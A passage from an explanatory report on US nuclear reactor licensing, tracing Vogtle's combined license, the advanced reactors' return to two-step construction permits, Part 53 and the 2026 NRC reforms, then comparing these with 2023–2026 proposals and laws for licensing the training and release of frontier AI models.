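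Georgia Power and its partners planned two AP1000s, Units 3 and 4, beside the existing Vogtle reactors. South Carolina Electric & Gas and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper planned two at the V.C. Summer plant. Vogtle got an early site permit in August 2009 and its combined licenses on February 10, 2012, and Summer got its combined licenses on March 30 (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin, *Recommendations to Improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Licensing and Approval Process*, 2023). These were the first combined licenses the NRC issued. It later approved six more projects, but none of their owners had started building by 2024.

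The NRC's staff finished their reviews of Vogtle and Summer in August 2011. The mandatory hearings, in which only the applicant and the staff take part, added about six months at Vogtle and seven at Summer. Burdick and his colleagues, who work at Idaho National Laboratory, want Congress to abolish these hearings because none of the 13 they examined reversed the staff's conclusions. But their table shows that the Vogtle and Summer hearings led to new license conditions, mainly because of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cast the only vote against Vogtle because he wanted a binding commitment that the owners would make all the Fukushima-related changes before operating.

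Vogtle's owners expected the reactors to open in 2016 and 2017 and to cost about $14 billion. Both projects soon fell behind. Westinghouse, which had agreed to absorb much of the extra cost, went bankrupt in March 2017. On July 31, 2017, Summer's owners abandoned their project after spending about $9 billion, and their customers kept paying for reactors that would never produce electricity. Vogtle's owners continued, with a company related to Georgia Power managing the work. Unit 3 entered commercial operation on July 31, 2023, and Unit 4 on April 29, 2024, each about seven years late. The total cost was nearly $35 billion.

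The license kept changing during construction. In *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, Kelli Roberts, the manager responsible for ITAAC at the new Vogtle units, counted 875 ITAAC for Unit 3 when the NRC issued the license and 398 after later amendments. Many of those amendments merged overlapping checks, so the NRC did not necessarily halve its demands, but the drop shows that even a list of tests fixed before construction could change a great deal afterward. By the end, the two Vogtle units had gone through 195 license amendment requests, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report*.

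Inspectors found faults throughout construction. In 2020 they identified two places where pipes or cables pass through the containment building that might not meet the limits in the engineering code. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classed this as a failure of design control. Inspectors later found that workers had not followed the drawings when installing supports for electrical cables that had to survive an earthquake. The agency rated both faults, and another in the cable spacing at four valves, as having very low safety significance. In August 2021 it told the company that it was considering stronger enforcement over two apparent violations from a special inspection of electrical work at Unit 3 (NRC, 2021).

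The NRC made its 52.103(g) finding for Unit 3 on August 3, 2022, five days after the company finished its ITAAC work. It based the finding mainly on its staff's inspections and their review of the company's notices (NRC, 2022). It authorized fuel loading at Unit 4 on July 28, 2023 (NRC, 2023).

Even then, Unit 3 was almost a year from commercial operation. Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022) had predicted several months of startup tests, in which operators would run the cooling and steam systems together at full temperature and pressure with fuel in the reactor. Although the plant had already passed every ITAAC, operators found during these tests that a cooling system pipe vibrated too much and needed more support.

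### How much of the delay came from licensing

The combined license spared the finished Vogtle units the years-long wait for permission to operate that completed plants had faced in the 1980s. Each unit received permission about a week after the company notified the NRC that all ITAAC were complete, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago 2024). The report attributes this partly to planning, since the NRC had expected a surge of notices at the end and had rehearsed for it with the company.

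The week excludes time spent on repairs, which counts as construction because a company sends its final notice only after fixing whatever the inspections found. The NRC also did not have to hold a hearing on the ITAAC at either unit. Vogtle therefore did not show how quickly the agency could resolve a serious objection, or how it would treat a nearly finished plant that could not meet one of its criteria.

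Design changes lengthened the initial licensing. Westinghouse filed a major revision of the AP1000 in 2007, a year after certification, and Vogtle and Summer had to update their applications each time the design changed. But after the licenses were issued, the opening dates slipped by seven years, so slow initial approval cannot explain most of the delay.

License amendments are a more plausible cause. Nist and Lopez-Santiago say the NRC almost always finished them by the date the company requested, and they conclude that the agency did not unnecessarily delay construction. But this is the NRC's judgment of its own work, and it leaves out the time engineers spent preparing each request and any work the company rearranged while it waited. None of the published reviews discussed here quantifies either effect. Russ Bell of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, complained that builders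 needed prior approval to change some design details even though the requirement added nothing to safety. NUMARC had feared something similar in 1989.

The large number of amendments had an earlier cause, though, which David Matthews, a former director of new reactor licensing at the NRC, described in Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan*. Even before the NRC approved the revised design, designers and customers were listing mistakes and construction difficulties that they would have to fix. If a change would not affect the safety findings, they could put it off until after the license was issued. This left a large backlog of changes once construction was under way, many of which needed amendments or exemptions.

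The two causes were connected. The design was unfinished in ways that mattered to builders, and the licensing process gave companies a reason to leave it that way, because reopening the application would have delayed the license. Once issued, the license made each postponed change more expensive. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) similarly says that certifications and combined licenses tend to freeze a design early, and that the need for significant design changes during construction contributed to Vogtle's delays and extra cost.

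The 1989 requirement for an essentially complete design had not prevented this. It gave the NRC enough detail to judge safety and engineers enough to write specifications, but it did not require anyone to show that crews could build the plant from the drawings, on schedule, with parts that suppliers could make.

Much of the trouble had little to do with licensing or design. US companies had not started and finished a new reactor in decades, and they had to rebuild their supply chains and train a workforce. Bell said early in the projects' troubles that the biggest problems had "little or nothing to do with" Part 52. He spoke for an industry that had pushed for the combined license, but test times at Vogtle partly support his claim. Reuters Events' *Vogtle’s troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus* reports that an important round of tests before fuel loading took 94 days at Unit 3 and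 42 at Unit 4. The two units had the same design and kind of license, so the improvement probably came from experience. But Jigar Shah, who ran the Energy Department's loan program, said his first lesson from Vogtle was to finish the design before starting construction.

On this evidence, construction problems and unfinished design caused most of the delay, and the licensing rules made late design changes slower and more expensive. Early approval was not enough to make a plant ready to build. The evidence covers only two sites and one reactor design, so it cannot show how the combined license would work for a plant that was ready.

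### What the NRC would change

Many of the NRC's own lessons concern the ITAAC. Some had vague terms, criteria that were too restrictive, or too little detail about how to carry out the check. The company and the inspectors sometimes disagreed about what counted as a pass, and settling this took extra time. Early notices describing how the company planned to complete an ITAAC were supposed to expose such problems, but some were too general to help. Nist and Lopez-Santiago recommend clearer wording and trial runs with the company before the real check.

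The NRC had also chosen in advance which ITAAC its staff would inspect. The construction schedule often changed, so inspectors had to adjust their plans to see particular jobs or miss them. The agency now wants inspectors to choose a representative sample of safety-related work as construction proceeds, giving more attention to riskier items.

Inspector staffing was also a problem. The NRC assigned resident inspectors according to the company's published schedule so that it would never hold up the work, and the company still paid for them when construction ran slowly. According to Roberts, inspectors had spent 143,000 hours on the two units by mid-2022, including travel and report writing. The NRC recorded 34,400 hours of direct inspection at Unit 3 and about 19,100 at Unit 4, which needed much less attention.

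In July 2024, Congress tried to get more benefit from this kind of repetition. A law reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Construction permits and operating licenses* requires the NRC to try to decide some combined license applications within 25 months of accepting them for review. To qualify, a company must use a certified design or one very similar to a reactor the NRC has already licensed, and build it at or next to the site of a current or former commercial reactor. Another AP1000 at an existing plant could use the faster process, but the first reactor of a new type usually could not.

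## Reactor developers return to two steps, 2023–2026

Since December 2023 the NRC has issued construction permits for several reactors cooled by molten salt, liquid sodium or gas. Their developers could have applied for combined licenses but chose the older two-step process in Part 50.

Developers probably chose two steps because a combined license application has to contain the final design, and their designs were unfinished. For a construction permit, a company needs only a preliminary design and a sound plan for completing it. It can apply earlier, then finish the engineering while it orders parts, prepares the site and builds. A construction permit also does not approve particular features unless the company asks, so engineers can usually revise them without the kind of license amendment that Vogtle's builders requested 195 times.

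The combined license also offered these companies less, because it saves the most work when an applicant can reuse a certified design, and the NRC had not certified any of their designs. The NRC also passed over the combined license when it proposed separate rules for very small reactors in May 2026. Its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) explains that the agency had designed the ITAAC for water-cooled reactors, and that a hearing on them could lengthen licensing. Under the proposal, a company with a finished design could apply for a construction permit and an operating license together and go through a single safety review, which would make the two-step process close to a combined license in practice.

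### The Kemmerer permit

TerraPower is building its first commercial reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, near a retiring coal plant. The reactor will produce 345 megawatts of electricity, and tanks of molten salt that store heat will let the plant deliver up to 500 megawatts for a few hours. In 2020 the Energy Department chose the project for a demonstration program and offered up to $2 billion toward its cost. The department wanted the plant running within seven years, but completion has slipped to about 2030.

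Like the Fermi plant of the 1950s, Kemmerer is a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Other sodium-cooled reactors have run since then, so the NRC had much more experience with them than the AEC had in 1956. POWER Magazine's *A Historic First* lists features the agency expects to make Kemmerer safer than earlier designs, including several separate coolant pumps and a system that isolates the core from earthquakes. The sodium is also at low pressure, so there would be little pressure to push radioactive material out of the reactor in an accident.

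TerraPower applied for a construction permit in March 2024, after years of discussions with NRC staff. The application ran to 14,000 pages, though it covered only a preliminary design. The NRC accepted it for review that May and planned to finish in 27 months, by August 2026. The staff completed their safety evaluation in December 2025, and the commissioners unanimously approved the permit on March 4, 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026) puts the decision five months ahead of the original schedule. The NRC's figure of nine months ahead covers only the staff's technical review.

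In their order, the commissioners found "no safety aspects that would preclude issuing the construction permit," but they stated that the decision "does not constitute approval of the design." The NRC granted four exemptions from its rules, covering the handling of the plant's more highly enriched fuel, the analysis of emergency core cooling, the company's finances and the method for deciding which equipment matters most for safety. Some of these were almost unavoidable, because the NRC had written much of Part 50 for water-cooled reactors.

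TerraPower's subsidiary has yet to make most of its final safety case. It expects to complete construction by February 28, 2031. It must submit a final safety analysis report on the plant as built. It must also apply for a separate operating license, as the NRC (2026) emphasized when it announced the permit. To start the plant soon after completion, the company will have to apply during construction.

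TerraPower has reduced how much of its plant the NRC needs to review. The reactor heats salt, which is stored and used to make steam for turbines in a separate part of the site. Chris Levesque, the company's chief executive, said this put roughly two-thirds of the plant under Wyoming's authority instead of the NRC's. The company broke ground on the non-nuclear part before it got its permit.

In 1989 the NRC had mostly refused to certify a reactor without the rest of its plant. It now accepts that a turbine-side failure at Kemmerer is not expected to affect the reactor. The molten salt between the reactor and the turbine side makes this plausible, but the NRC based that view on a preliminary design and will have to check it against the final design in the operating license review.

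### Test reactors and a chemical plant

Kairos Power received a permit before Kemmerer did, in December 2023, for Hermes, a small test reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. It received another in November 2024 for Hermes 2, which will also generate electricity. The second review took 60 percent less staff effort than the first, according to POWER Magazine, because reviewers could build on their earlier work. Kairos is using the two-step process to build small reactors before a commercial one, much as Harvey Brooks of the AEC's advisory committee might have wanted.

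In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Seadrift, Texas. The developer, X-energy, designed them to supply electricity and steam. The NRC (2026) called the permit its third of the year for an advanced reactor. Each fuel particle has a coating that holds in radioactive material at very high temperatures. X-energy expects the coating to justify an emergency planning zone of about a quarter of a mile, compared with 10 miles for a conventional plant. A zone that small could avoid disputes like those at Shoreham and Seabrook.

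Dow has not decided whether to build. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the company expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, after more engineering. It wants the design, equipment and materials in place before it commits most of the money.

This is a more cautious use of the two-step process than building while the design develops. Dow already knows that the NRC accepts the site and the general type of reactor, and it can finish the design before pouring any concrete. A company that does this gets the early assurance of a construction permit and avoids much of the rework that made plants so expensive in the 1970s and 1980s. The law does not require companies to wait, and TerraPower planned to start nuclear construction within weeks of its approval.

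### Part 53 keeps both processes

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any type of reactor, and gave it until the end of 2027. The NRC published those rules, Part 53, on March 30, 2026. Part 53 replaces many requirements specific to water-cooled reactors with general safety goals, and it leaves Parts 50 and 52 in force.

Part 53 offers both a combined license and the two-step process. Its licensing rules, set out in eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals*, repeat section 50.35's four findings for a construction permit almost word for word, including the one that lets applicants leave some technical information for the final safety report. A permit still doesn't approve any design feature unless the applicant requests that approval.

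The new rules are more specific about what a company can postpone. They start from the information needed to certify a complete design, then allow the company to submit parts that "are not fully developed." The company must submit a plan for the missing analysis, tests or experience for each safety feature it has not yet proved. The plan must give "reasonable confidence" that the proof will be ready when the company applies to operate. The operating license application must then show that research has resolved every safety question identified at the first step.

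This makes it harder to lose track of a known gap. If the AEC had required such a plan for emergency core cooling in 1966, its staff would at least have had a written commitment to compare with the slipping schedule of the Loss-of-Fluid Test. The plan would not have sped up the research, and such a plan covers only the gaps that someone has noticed.

Part 53 also keeps a version of the 1987 rule that lets the NRC consider a utility's own emergency plan when state or local officials will not cooperate. The NRC adopted that rule during the disputes over the Shoreham and Seabrook plants.

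### Building before any permit

On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed a much broader set of changes in a document of more than 550 pages. Two of the changes would allow some construction before a company has a permit or combined license.

The first proposal would narrow the definition of construction. The 1954 Act requires a permit to construct a reactor but does not define construction, so the NRC can change when a company needs permission by rewriting a regulation. Since 2007 its definition has covered everything with a reasonable connection to radiation safety or security. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would limit the definition to parts of the plant whose construction could affect their ability to perform an important safety function. A company could build the rest without the NRC's permission, and that work would not need a federal environmental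 review unless another agency had to authorize it.

The company would decide for itself which equipment falls under the new definition. Under a method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 and that TerraPower used at Kemmerer, engineers estimate how likely different accidents are and how much each piece of equipment does to prevent or limit them. Equipment that contributes little would usually fall outside the definition. The NRC encourages companies that plan a lot of early work to discuss their classifications with its staff first, but the proposal would not require them to. The NRC could still impose operating requirements on anything they had built.

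The second change would create a general license, a standing permission that any company could use if it met the conditions. The company could start building much of its plant as soon as the NRC accepted its application for review. It could not start on the reactor vessel, the coolant system, or the systems that control the chain reaction and remove heat. Several other conditions would apply:

- The NRC must already have approved the design for repeated use, after an opportunity for a hearing.
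- A plant of that design must have been built under NRC oversight and put into operation.
- The new site must fall within the limits on earthquakes, floods and other hazards that the NRC approved for the design.
- The company must allow inspections and have a plan to repair environmental damage.

The two changes would help different companies, although Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes them as one. A developer with a new type of reactor could use the narrower definition for its turbines and storage tanks, but could not use the general license until its first plant was running.

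Both changes weaken one of the original reasons for a construction permit, which was to have the agency review a company's plans before the company spent much money. The NRC responds that work under the general license would be entirely at the company's risk and would have "no bearing on the issuance of a license." PRDC built the Fermi plant on the same terms, which did not reassure the unions.

The general license is easier to defend than the Fermi permit was, because it would apply only to copies of a working plant and would exclude the most dangerous systems. The narrower definition carries more risk for a new type of reactor, because it relies on the company's own analysis of which parts matter before anyone has run a full-size version. A mistake might not be found until the operating license review, when the part is already in place.

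Comments on the proposal closed on August 31, 2026, and it was still not final on October 28. That day, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under President Donald Trump's executive order on the NRC.

### Test evidence from other departments

The NRC finalized that other rule on October 22, 2026, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026). It covers reactors that the Energy Department or the War Department, formerly the Defense Department, has authorized and tested. A company that wants to sell a commercial version can now cite the earlier authorization as evidence that the design's safety features work.

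The company still has to show how that authorization satisfies the NRC's own requirements. The NRC rule also requires the company to account for any differences in the design, its hazards, its site or the assumptions behind the safety analysis. Tests of a small reactor at a remote government laboratory, for instance, may not show how a larger one would behave near a town.

Critics of early reactors had wanted more testing. In 1956 the AEC's advisory committee worried that the Fermi plant had no prototype, and in 1989 the NRC expected that most reactors not cooled by water would need one. A working demonstration can reveal problems that calculations would not, and the NRC would waste that evidence if it ignored the results.

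Adopting another department's conclusions is riskier than using its measurements. Under the executive order, the NRC should review only new risks in the commercial version, not those the other department has already addressed. But the Energy Department also promotes and pays for new reactors, and Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 partly to separate those jobs from safety regulation. The final rule lets the NRC ask for more evidence, so the rule's effect will depend on how closely reviewers examine what the other departments send them.

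### Speed and independence

Two measures pushed the NRC toward faster licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to revise its mission statement to recognize the benefits of nuclear power. In its press releases, the NRC now describes its work as including "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society." Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on May 23, 2025, requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to make a final decision on any application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months.

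Supporters argue that the old rules made companies and reviewers spend time on matters with little effect on safety. Reviewers who spend less time on turbines, for example, can spend more on the reactor. When the NRC (2026) announced the July proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism." The agency estimates that the proposal would save industry and the government $1.86 billion in total, or about $800 million after discounting future savings at 7 percent a year.

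The recent permits are the best evidence that the NRC can work faster, but they do not clearly support rewriting the rules, because the agency beat its schedule under the existing Part 50. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power, praised the Kemmerer review for becoming much more efficient "without major changes to the regulations" and credited the new mission statement. The NRC has also pointed to better-organized review teams and more direct audits of the company's work.

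Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), who are sympathetic to the industry, make a related argument in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*. They want to speed up licensing, abolish the mandatory hearings and cut application fees. But they count more than 25 new rulemakings under the executive order and warn of "a real risk of overcorrection." So much change at once could slow the NRC down while staff and companies learn the new rules. It could also damage public confidence in the agency's independence, and developers need that confidence for their projects to survive a change of government.

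Opponents of the industry already see a loss of protection. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, Edwin Lyman, who directs the group's work on nuclear safety, criticizes a proposal on guarding plants against attack, which is separate from two-step licensing. He says its clear objective is to save owners money. His complaint shows why some people will distrust the whole package of rules, whatever the merits of each one.

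The 18-month limit could also affect the two steps differently. An agency short of time on a construction permit can leave a hard question for the operating license, which could make the second step harder. No later approval follows the review of the finished plant, so if reviewers need more time then, they must miss the deadline, refuse the license or attach conditions to it.

The executive order also directs the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for requiring design changes once construction is under way. The July proposal applies such thresholds to plants under Parts 52 and 53 that use a certified design or a factory manufacturing license, where the NRC has already approved the design. They would make much less sense for a plant like Kemmerer, whose design the NRC has not approved.

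### What the operating licenses will have to settle

The return to two steps suggests that the combined license never removed the need for a process suited to unfinished designs. The combined license works best for a complete design that companies mean to build repeatedly. The developer of a new type of reactor needs to settle the site and basic concept, raise money and order parts before it can answer every safety question. A construction permit allows this, but TerraPower, Kairos and X-energy still have to finish their engineering. If they answer a safety question only after construction starts, acting on the answer may be expensive.

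A quick construction permit also doesn't reliably predict how long the operating license will take. Longstreth and colleagues describe two reactors at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. The first got its construction permit in 1970 and its operating license in 1976. The second got its permit in 1974 but did not get its license until 1987, mostly because the NRC's requirements and the industry's fortunes had changed.

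Kemmerer's operating license review will be the first to show how the NRC now handles a finished commercial reactor of a new type. If TerraPower's research resolves the open questions and the plant matches its design, the review could go smoothly without revealing how firm the agency is. A serious problem in a part already installed would reveal much more, because the NRC would have to decide whether to demand the repair with a deadline approaching and up to $2 billion of federal money in the plant.

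## Proposals and rules for approving AI in stages, 2023–2026

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government might require licenses and tests for developing and releasing the most capable AI models. Over the next two years, researchers developed several versions of this idea. They borrowed more from the rules for aircraft and drugs than from reactor licensing, but their proposals often had a similar two-step structure, with one permission to train a model and another to release it.

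### Licenses for development and deployment

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic version of staged approval. Its 24 contributors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The proposal begins with a deployment license, which a developer would need before releasing a frontier model widely. To get it, the developer would have to show that it had met a set of safety standards.

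Most of the evidence would come from testing the finished model. The developer would check for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone without training to make a biological weapon, and for how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would need enough time and access to check the results. The tests could lead to several outcomes:

- The developer could release a model that was very unlikely to pose severe risks.
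- If the tests left significant doubt, the developer could release the model but would have to watch it closely, perhaps for 12 months.
- If only some uses were dangerous, the developer could release the model with safeguards against those uses.
- If nobody could reduce a severe risk enough, the developer would keep the model secure and unreleased, and consider deleting it.

Anderljung and colleagues doubted that a deployment license would be enough for very dangerous models. A thief could steal a model before its release, and developers use models internally and try them out on a small scale first. A company might also sell what a model produces without ever releasing the model. The researchers therefore suggested adding a development license, under which the regulator could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

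These checks mostly concern the company, so they require much less foresight than a reactor construction permit. To issue that permit, the NRC has to predict that open safety questions will have satisfactory answers by the time the plant is finished. A regulator could grant this kind of development license without predicting whether the model would ever be fit for release. The closest comparisons in the paper are the special certificates that experimental aircraft need for test flights and the federal program that registers and inspects laboratories holding dangerous germs and toxins. The paper also proposes tests at checkpoints partway through training, which would work like an interim review.

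"Frontier AI Regulation" did not recommend licensing the models of 2023. It argued that licensing would be justified only for the riskiest AI work, once there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. It warned that a hasty law would lock in immature practices and that a regulator without enough expertise would come to depend on the companies. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98 percent agreed that leading developers should assess risks before deployment and 94 percent agreed that they should do so before training. But the experts were endorsing good practice by companies, and many might still have opposed a government license.

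### From notification to preapproval

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, described how a government could move gradually from existing reporting duties to preapproval. The 2023 US *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI required developers to report training runs that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any model had used at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

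Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested three steps for the period before training:

1. The company tells the government that it plans a large training run.
2. It also submits a risk assessment, which might take the form of a safety case. This would cover the model's expected capabilities and risks, the security of the project and the plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on it or carry it out themselves.
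3. The regulator decides whether the run can go ahead, and refuses if it cannot be confident that the risks are low enough.

Belfield also wanted a "release gate," where independent bodies, such as the AI safety institutes that several governments had set up, would test the trained model. If the results were not good enough, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further post-training. To enforce the system, governments could deny advanced chips to companies that refused to take part, and auditors could check data centers for secret training runs.

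He argued that a risk assessment would add little work, because companies already plan these runs carefully. That is plausible for the first two steps but less so for preapproval, because the company has to wait for an answer. A month's delay to a reactor was expensive even before construction began, and an AI developer would also lose money while the chips in its data center sat idle.

Belfield mentioned that nuclear plants need safety cases for both construction and operation, but most of his nuclear comparisons were to international arrangements. He proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and an agreement on chips modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He thought the comparison worked because frontier training required huge, visible facilities and scarce chips, so governments would have to watch only five to ten companies.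 He acknowledged that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed the need for such facilities.

### Training authorization and certification

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a similar scheme in much more detail. In it, a Federal AI Administration inside the Energy Department would follow procedures based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. These procedures would apply to any model that its developer planned to train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

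The developer would first apply for a training authorization. The application would describe the model, its training data and its planned use, and give a timetable showing the amount of computing at each stage. It would explain the safety measures for the training run and the security of the data centers. Most unusually, it would forecast the model's test performance at successive checkpoints, with margins of error. A board of independent experts and agency officials would examine the reasoning behind the forecasts before letting training begin.

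During training, the agency would compare each checkpoint with the developer's forecast. If the model fell outside the margins, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts and perhaps strengthen its security. The board could also stop the run. Salvador's example is a model that, a third of the way through training, already matches the best existing models and is still improving quickly.

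These are interim reviews much like those in the AEC staff memo of the 1950s. The memo's main difficulty was that the AEC could schedule a review only for a feature that someone already suspected. Salvador's agency would partly avoid this, because a missed forecast could alert it to something nobody had predicted, if the tests measured the affected abilities.

While the model was training, the agency and the developer would agree on a list of requirements for release and a test for each one. Afterward, the developer would run the tests. The agency would have full access to the model, repeat a sample of the tests and perhaps run some of its own. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could supply more evidence, change the model or apply for a more limited use. If the developer changed the model, it would have to repeat a large share of the tests.

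Salvador treats internal use as a form of deployment, which closes a gap in the simplest two-step scheme. A model for trusted employees would still need approval, though it might face fewer requirements about bias, for example.

The list of requirements resembles the ITAAC in a combined license, but ITAAC only check that a plant matches a design the NRC has already judged safe. Salvador's requirements would have to establish that the model itself is safe, and he counts writing a complete list among the biggest obstacles to his plan.

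He chose aviation partly for its safety record, noting that only two people had died on US commercial flights since 2010. That figure excludes the 346 people killed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. His report treats reactor licensing as a warning. He notes that critics have accused approval regulation of stifling innovation, and cites a paper on the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay.

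### Citing the reactor permits

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether approval regulation would survive in US courts. Alex Mark is at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both organizations concerned with AI risk. The paper considers a system in which a developer needs permission to train a model, to publish its weights and to offer access through a programming interface. It refers directly to the NRC's two permits and takes the NRC as a model for preventing accidents, the FAA for certification, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for following a product through several stages.

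They make limited use of the reactor example. They note that a nuclear developer must meet requirements for both a construction permit and an operating license, and suggest that frontier models will need their own safety features, such as isolation from outside networks and protection against copying of their weights. They do not discuss how much evidence the permit and the license each require. They also write that approval regulation would make developers present a safety case for release "before development even commences." This requirement is closer to a combined license than to the two-step process, whose main purpose is to let a company start building before it can make its full case.

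Their legal analysis is more useful for designing a staged system:

- **Authority.** Congress would probably have to pass a new law, because courts are reluctant to let agencies claim major powers under old ones.
- **Speed.** An agency's normal procedures for writing rules might be too slow to keep up with AI.
- **Free speech.** They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if it protected more, they expect courts to accept a licensing system with proper procedural safeguards. Courts have not settled how far the amendment protects software.
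- **Due process.** The law should state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

The last point was central to the Fermi case, in which judges disagreed about whether a construction permit gave the company a claim to an operating license. An AI law with two approvals could avoid that dispute by stating that permission to train a model gives the developer no right to release it. Officials could still feel pressure to approve an expensive model, but a refusal would be easier to defend in court.

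### Objections to licensing

Neel Guha and colleagues examined licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They warned that proposals often do not match the harm they are meant to prevent, and that licensing could be hard to carry out and bad for competition. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) whether drug-style approval would suit frontier models. They found that it fit poorly in several ways, but thought better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could help.

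The first difficulty Carpenter and Ezell raise is defining the product. A drug has a fixed formula, but developers and customers can keep changing a model and build it into other software. Belfield and Salvador answer this partly with a threshold for computing power, which a company can calculate before training. A regulator can use the threshold to choose which projects to examine, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as methods improve. Salvador acknowledges that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion weights but performed worse than a 2023 model with 7 billion. He would let the agency cover smaller models with unusual features, and he wants research into better ways of choosing which models to cover.

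Both groups also doubted that anyone knew enough to write good tests. Drug regulators look for a fairly well-understood range of harms, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a very capable general-purpose model. As a partial answer, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make a model safe and secure, while regulators closely supervise how companies meet them. More specific rules would follow as knowledge improved. The paper argues that regulators can judge a company's safety practices before knowing enough to prescribe them in detail.

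The AEC did something similar in 1965 with its general design criteria, which some of its own advisers found too vague. Broad principles would probably work at first for a handful of AI companies, but a refused applicant would have good grounds to complain that nobody had told it what was required.

The need for supervision makes Guha and colleagues' concern about expertise more serious. Governments compete for specialists with some of the richest companies. Anderljung and colleagues shared this concern and urged governments to invest in staff, and Salvador would put outside experts on his review boards. These suggestions are reasonable, but a government would have to act on them before licensing began. A reviewer who relied on the applicant to explain its evidence would add little to the company's internal checks.

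Licensing also tends to favor large developers, which could spread the cost over many products, while a new competitor might have to pay for a full review before it had any customers. A high computing threshold would exempt most small companies, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for the rest. This approach works better while frontier models are very expensive to train, because if computing became cheaper, a fixed threshold would gradually cover more companies with fewer resources.

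Carpenter and Ezell's concern about harms that spread is a stronger argument against copying drug regulation than against staged approval in general. A drug mainly endangers the people who take it, but a stolen or misused model could hurt people who never used it. Reactors also threaten people who get no direct benefit from them, which is one reason the law controls them before they operate. The comparison with reactors works less well for their other concern, that many companies help to build and adapt an AI system, because one company holds a reactor's license and is responsible for the whole plant.

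### State and European laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed duties at both stages but did not become law. The bill covered models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down and write a safety plan. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything other than training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm.

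Like Salvador's scheme, SB 1047 would have covered a developer's internal use of its models, but the developer would have made both decisions itself. California's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules and asked a court to stop it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

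In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law relies mainly on disclosure and does not require developers to get permission to train, use or release a model. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a report on that model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

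The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk." The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the notice can be due before training ends. According to Schuett and colleagues, the Act also requires developers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply, a developer normally sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the model's risks by the time it puts the model on the market.

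The Commission does not have to approve the report before release, but since August 2026 it has had the power to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A European refusal would therefore usually come after release. That could work for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but would be of little use once people had downloaded the weights.

### Bills and promises in Washington

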